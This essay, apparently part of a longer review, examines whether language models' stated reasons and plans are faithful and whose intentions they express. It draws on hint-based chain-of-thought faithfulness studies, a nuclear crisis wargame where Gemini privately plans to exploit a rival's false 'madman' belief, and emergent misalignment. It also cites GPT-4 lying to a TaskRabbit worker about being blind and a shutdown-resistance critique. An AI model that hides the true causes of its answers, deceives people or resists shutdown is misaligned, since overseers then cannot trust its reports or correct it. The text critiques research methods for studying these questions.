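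In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the first approach to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

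Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each type of hint pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models were not clearly more faithful.

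| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden labels in the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The lowest rate may be partly an artefact. Only 650 switches followed the hint about an earlier conversation, and just reordering the options in the same number of runs produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 were also accidental, and the reasoning in those cases rightly left out the hint, the rate for the others would be about 50%.

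The rates also depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. When a second method searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to other models, the rate of acknowledging the professor was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Reasoning can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main results, nearly twice its score in the 2025 study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

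In Young's rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Final answers are often short, which may explain some of the difference. This is Young's most relevant result for simulation because a researcher who asks a persona for its reasons usually reads the final answer.

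These rates come from exam questions and don't carry over directly to personas. Playing a character may make the problem worse, because some influences on a model's answer would make no sense as the character's reasons. For example, reordering the details in GPT-3.5-Turbo's personas sometimes changed its simulated support for a policy. No voter would give the order of those details as her reason for opposing abortion limits, so a rationale that stays fully in character has to leave it out.

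### When people misreport their own reasons

People's explanations can be wrong as well. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. In choice blindness experiments, a person chooses between two options, such as photographs, and the researcher secretly hands over the one they rejected. Many people don't notice and explain why they chose it.

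An unfaithful rationale does not by itself make a simulation more realistic. A model that prefers one pair of stockings and praises the fabric reproduces only what shoppers say. To simulate their mistake, it would also need to be influenced by the stockings' position in the same way as shoppers, and to stop being influenced under the same conditions.

A language model could easily imitate choice blindness for the wrong reason. If a researcher edits the transcript so that a persona appears to have chosen the other photograph, the model will probably defend that choice, because the transcript is its only record of what it chose. A person has seen both photographs and chosen one, so they can misremember the choice. The edited transcript can't reproduce how often people notice the swap or what helps them notice it, because both depend on human attention and memory.

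*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives an example of a model's explanation that may be accurate about the model but not about people. The researchers told models about human choices between two invented currencies, such as 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. The larger number is enough to explain that choice, so the choice isn't evidence that people like Tenits. But the models then favoured options in the currency people had chosen, and in every explanation it gave, ChatGPT-4o inferred that people preferred that currency. That inference probably affected the model's choices, but it can't explain the choices of the people it was copying, who had no such preference.

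Some evidence does suggest that people and models share a reasoning process. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that they make similar mistakes in everyday reasoning. People who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again, so they weren't just guessing. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared process than shared correct answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. Still, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) concludes that models making the same choices as people is not enough to show a shared process. For instance, the models it tested lacked people's unstable reactions to price.

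Hullman and colleagues note that researchers have spent years learning when people's explanations go wrong and how to detect it. Researchers have much less experience with models' explanations, and the methods developed for people may not work on models.

### Reasons that improve predictions

Even reasons invented by a model can make a simulation more accurate. In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) built personas from people's demographics and eight of their earlier answers, then had a model write a reason for each answer. Adding these reasons to the personas raised GPT-4's accuracy on a set of opinion questions from 49.6% to as much as 54.4%. Having the model reason about the new question instead didn't help.

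In a smaller test, 100 people wrote reasons for their own answers. Personas with these real reasons were 48.5% accurate, compared with 46.7% with the best invented reasons and 39.4% with no reasons. The difference between real and invented reasons was not statistically significant.

Joshi and colleagues caution that the invented reasons may not be the true ones. They used several psychological theories to generate the reasons. One man had said that he was somewhat dissatisfied with his job. Depending on the theory, he lacked a sense of achievement or wanted more social contact or new experiences. In another version, he had moved from manual labour to community work, where paperwork was wearing him down. All the kinds of reason did about equally well on the opinion questions, with accuracies between 53.5% and 54.4%, so accuracy gave no grounds for choosing between these accounts of him.

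An invented reason can help a model predict someone's answers because it brings in other things that tend to be true of similar people. If dissatisfied workers often favour shorter hours, a made-up story about exhaustion may lead the model to predict correctly that a dissatisfied man favours them, even if his real complaint is his pay.

Such a reason can fit behavior in the Trust Game and still fail in another game. Suppose half the players who send $7 in the Trust Game expect a return and the other half like giving. A simulation that labels them all "trusting" predicts every gift correctly. In the Dictator Game, where the recipient can't send money back, the generous players still send $7, but those who expected a return send only $3. If the simulation predicts $3 for everyone, it is wrong by $4 for half the players. The Trust Game results couldn't reveal this error because both motives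 led to the same gift.

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) built this kind of explanation into training. Their system describes a user's beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and communication style, then writes a response such as a news comment or book review. During training, another language model scores both the descriptions and the response against what the real user wrote.

Across six datasets, HumanLM's responses scored an average of 13.2% for how well they matched the real ones, compared with 10.4% for the best alternative. In a separate study, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies from three simulations. HumanLM's reply was the closest 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. Describing a user's state of mind before writing the response therefore seems to help, although all the dataset scores were low.

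Wu and colleagues say that their system captures users' underlying states, but they count a state as correct if it fits what the user wrote. In their own example, someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. "Values honesty" would look like a mistake if it were judged by that sentence alone.

The 111 participants could have provided a better check by describing their beliefs and emotions before seeing any simulated reply. A match would show that HumanLM can predict how people describe themselves. To test whether an emotion such as anger shapes what they write, researchers would have to change that emotion. They could, for example, add an apology to the post to make some participants less angry, then compare the change in their replies with the change HumanLM predicts.

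## Whether a persona's stated intentions belong to the model

A persona can state a plan as well as a reason. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash played the president of State Alpha, and a random accident made the president escalate further than Gemini had chosen. Gemini wrote in its private notes that the accident had probably made the rival think the president was more of a risk-taker than he really was. It added, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains."

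This is a plan to profit from someone's false belief. It could belong to at least four candidates, so it helps to ask whose plan it is before reporting that an AI plotted to deceive.

| Possible owner | What the claim would mean |
|---|---|
| The words | The sentence expresses a plan, as a line in a novel can, whatever produced it. |
| The character | Within the story, the president plans to exploit the rival's mistake. |
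| The Assistant | The persona that post-training produces, which users know as Gemini, has its own plan to mislead. |
| The network | The trained program underneath has an aim that it pursues through whichever persona it produces. |

These claims lead to different predictions. A plan that belongs only to the character should disappear when the role ends. If the plan is the Assistant's, it should also appear in other roles and in ordinary conversations. If the network itself has an aim, that aim could affect even text outside the Assistant's voice, such as the user's side of a conversation.

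### Role play and the intentional stance

People often predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance". Shanahan notes that we can say a thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold without expecting to chat with it about the weather. If we say that ChatGPT "thinks" a certain player is the Wimbledon champion, we do expect to be able to talk to it about tennis, so it is easier to forget that we may be speaking loosely.

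In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest keeping the everyday vocabulary but applying it only to the character, as the essay *Simulators* does. They add that there is no authentic voice behind the roles. On this account, the plan to deceive belongs only to the president that Gemini is playing.

Researchers can still tell different kinds of falsehood apart under this account. A chatbot making things up will give very different answers when someone regenerates its reply, while one playing an honest character with outdated information will keep giving the same wrong answer. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might keep naming France as champions.

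A chatbot playing a liar may repeat itself too, but its lies should depend on what the listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only a car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer should lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A researcher can play both customers and compare the answers. In the crisis game, the equivalent test would be to tell Gemini that the rival has found out about the accident. If Gemini still tried to exploit the rival's mistake, its plan would have little to do with what the rival believed.

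A chatbot that is only playing a swindler can still do real harm if it can send emails and persuade someone to transfer money. Shanahan later argued that access to tools such as email narrows the gap between playing a role and having an intention. An assistant that plans a purchase and then makes it has, in a narrow sense, carried out an intention. He does not extend this to needs or desires. The agents he describes have no body, personal history or autobiographical memory, so he considers any wish to survive that they express to be role play.

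The 2023 account was about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how post-training affects that account. The models in the crisis game were post-trained, so a plan there could belong to the Assistant.

### What the crisis game shows

Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one game for each model against a copy of itself. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced what it would do and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

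Gemini's plan is weak evidence about how human leaders think, because the prompt supplied most of it. The prompt described the president as cautious and concerned with his image. The game also told Gemini that the escalation was an accident and hid this from the rival. The word "madman" is also familiar from writing about Richard Nixon's foreign policy. Elsewhere the models repeated the prompt almost word for word. For example, the prompt described the other leader's decision style as "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini used the same phrase about its own style when playing him.

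The models' actions also differed from those of real leaders. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, while no country has used them in war since 1945. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, although both sides made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis. The rules may partly explain this, because the side that acted more aggressively gained territory each turn, and territory decided the winner. Payne also cites a 2024 wargame study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

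The games give more evidence about differences between the models. Announcements matched actions on 75% of GPT-5.2's turns, 72% of Claude's and 50% of Gemini's. According to Payne, each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. All three models were given the same leader profiles, so the profiles can't by themselves explain why Gemini's leaders were the least reliable.

Unreliable announcements are not necessarily deceptive. Payne argues that Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes and then acted more aggressively than it had announced at high stakes. Its announcements matched 84% of its least aggressive actions, 27% of those in the middle range and 40% of the most aggressive.

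The way the study scores the options may explain part of this pattern. Each option has a hidden number of points, and an action matches if it is within 50 points of the announcement. Most conventional options are 10 points apart, so Claude could be off by four steps and still match. Nearly all the options in the middle and upper ranges are at least 100 points apart, so being off by one step counts as a mismatch. Sorting the turns by action adds to the effect, because the actions with the most points will usually exceed what was announced, even when the announcements are honest.

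It is also unclear whom a false announcement could have misled. One appendix says that neither side saw the other's announcement until the next turn, when it appeared next to the action. A false announcement could still damage or build a reputation, but it couldn't disguise the move it accompanied. (Another passage does describe announcements as a way to communicate within a turn.)

In the most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then on the 19th announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. The game's accident rule escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2's announcement on that turn matched the action it chose.

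GPT-5.2 did respond to changed circumstances, as an agent with a plan should. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight that had one. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling in deadline games would have been about 3%. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200, while Claude's and Gemini's barely changed. But the deadline games also used different stories, including one in which hesitation meant annihilation, so the deadline may not have been the cause. A character who prefers restraint but fears defeat would also change its behavior in this way, so the result doesn't show that the plan was the Assistant's.

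### Can a character have a mind?

Saying that the president plans to deceive may be only a convenient way of talking. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion. Different data centres may process successive steps of one conversation, and only a record of the text connects those steps.

Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They start from Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of something than listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation on a grid, following a moving "glider" is easier than tracking every square. Similarly, something has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives more efficient, accurate and robust predictions than any lower-level description.

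They test this idea on Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's behaviour from her desire for order at court, but he can predict it at least as well from Roberta's beliefs about the queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when she steps out of the role. Roberta's and Callum's minds are therefore enough to explain the game, without a separate mind for the queen.

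They argue that a chatbot's character is different because no player is behind it. Several copies of a model, or different models, may contribute to one conversation, and the network on its own shows no coherent psychology. But the character is not only in the user's imagination, as Wilson is, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users who disagree about whether a character will refuse a request can ask it and find out who was right, whereas two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wants. The character's continuity lies in the conversation, so different machines in Birch's data centres can sustain it, much as a series of men play the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*.

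Keeling and Street call this a plausibility case. It depends on Dennett's view of mental states. They take no position on whether characters are conscious. Someone who thinks that only a being with its own needs can have real intentions won't be persuaded by successful predictions.

Even if their argument is right, it doesn't show that the president's plan is the Assistant's. If the Assistant has a mind and is playing the president, the president is like Roberta's queen, whose plans aren't Roberta's. If the network produces the president directly, with no Assistant behind him, the president is the better candidate for having a mind. Each model's style was consistent across both leaders, which is some reason to suspect a player behind the role.

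Their standard can at least be tested. The models in the crisis game often reasoned about the rival's beliefs and intentions before forecasting its next move, and between 51% and 66% of their forecasts were within 50 points. Payne doesn't compare this accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last action. If that rule did as well, talk of intentions would have added nothing to the predictions.

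### The Assistant as a selected persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the Assistant itself has traits worth studying. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They accept that a base model can simulate many characters, but say that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose personality, preferences and goals then largely determine how the product behaves. They think it is reasonable to talk about the Assistant's psychology, even if it is risky to talk about the network's.

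A surprising result called emergent misalignment gives some evidence that training adjusts a character. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, its answers also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. Training on the same code didn't have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits this explanation because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice.

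This view predicts that the Assistant's traits will carry over between situations, but not that they are fixed. Marks and colleagues cite a study that found a direction in a network's internal activity corresponding to being the Assistant. Before post-training, the same direction represented helpful, professional human characters. Some conversations, including emotional ones, moved models away from this direction, and the models then behaved less like the Assistant.

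Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits fully explain the model's behavior. At one extreme, the network is like an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, which researchers call the "shoggoth" view after a fictional monster. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals. In between, it might contain a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve a goal of its own, such as keeping users engaged.

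One of their experiments tests whether the Assistant's preferences appear outside its own turns. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. In one example, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it usually favoured the preferred task, while the base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

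This is evidence against the idea that post-training changes only what the Assistant says, since the sentence was the user's. But it doesn't establish that the network wants anything. The Assistant's preferences may affect other text, or the model may have learned to steer any text away from dangerous content. The model also changed the subject when given the start of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation. Repeating the coin toss with two harmless tasks, one preferred and one not, would help distinguish a preference from a learned aversion to harm.

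### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look for an intention in the network's internal activity. Traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up correspond to directions in that activity, often called persona vectors. Adding one of these vectors to the activity makes the model show more of the trait. Marks and colleagues cite a study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, which was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning the feature up increased the misbehaviour and turning it down reduced it, so the feature helps cause the behaviour. This could not have been established from transcripts alone.

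It is harder to tell whose trait a feature represents. Keeling and Street quote a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, which found that networks represent the emotion relevant at each point in a text. These representations don't by themselves track any one individual's feelings, although a network may do so by combining them across the conversation. If a representation of fear became active during the crisis game, it might concern the president, the rival or a frightened public, so it wouldn't show that the Assistant was afraid.

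Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons so readily because they don't feel the fear that restrains people. Researchers could test whether a model's representation of fear matters by strengthening it and seeing whether the model escalates less. If it does, that would show that the representation can restrain the simulated leader, but not whether anything feels afraid.

Asking the model about its own state is less reliable. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot may say that it has thought of an object and answer every question consistently. But Shanahan and colleagues point out that if the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different one, so it can't have settled on an object at the start. Models also make false claims about themselves in other situations. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine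 business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

A better test of introspection would use an internal state that researchers control. They could add a persona vector on some trials and not others, then ask the model whether anything is unusual. A model that can introspect should report the change more often when the vector is present, and before its own text reveals it. Without a check like this, Gemini's claim that its leader's bravado hides cool calculation could just be more text written in character.

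### The danger of striking transcripts

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. Many researchers then believed that apes were learning human language, persuaded by stories like that of Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

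In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told the worker it was blind. People often tell this story without mentioning that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also note that an actor can convincingly play an autocrat who locks up dissidents. We learn little from the performance about what the actor believes or would do offstage.

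They recommend comparing dramatic scenarios with dull ones. When a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down, and sometimes keeps working, it can look like self-preservation, but a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver just as often without alarming anyone. The crisis game has no such comparison. Researchers could add one by keeping the rules and replacing the two nuclear powers with two bakeries in a price war. If Gemini's announcements were just as unreliable there, its behaviour would have little to do with war.

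Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence about scheming because they take the risk seriously, and they don't claim that it is impossible. Their comparison of a model to an actor is limited, because an actor leaves the role when the play ends, while a company may give a model real tools and keep it in the role all day.

### What would justify attributing an intention

Four kinds of evidence would together support the claim that a model, and not just its character, intends to deceive. The table applies them to the crisis game.

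| Evidence | Test | Explanation it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour persists across personas and wordings | Change the leader, reword the prompt and use the bakeries | The prompt or the character supplied the plan |
| It responds to incentives | Make deception useless, or tell the model that the rival knows the truth | The model has a fixed habit |
| Actions follow the plan | Check whether later moves exploit the false belief | The plan was only talk |
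| Internal representations cause it | Suppress a representation of deception and see whether the misleading moves stop | The behaviour looks deceptive but has another cause |

Persistence across personas, goal-directed behavior and internal representations are each too weak alone to show that an intention belongs to the model. A preference for whichever option comes first may persist in every persona without being an intention. A well-played villain responds to incentives and carries out his plans, so this behavior may belong only to the character. An internal representation of deception may be active simply because the story contains a liar. The case that the intention is the model's becomes strong when the model misleads people even while playing roles that don't call for deception, does so only when it helps to reach the same goal, and stops when researchers suppress the representation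 behind it.

Even then, the intention could belong to the Assistant or to the network. Researchers could look for the same goal in the base model and in text outside the Assistant's lines, as in the coin-toss experiment. If the goal appeared only in the Assistant's lines, that would be evidence that it belongs to the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues give an example that shows why internal evidence matters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Either way, the user gets the false impression that the network lacks this knowledge, but in the second case a search for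 a dishonest persona would find nothing, because Bob really doesn't know what happened.
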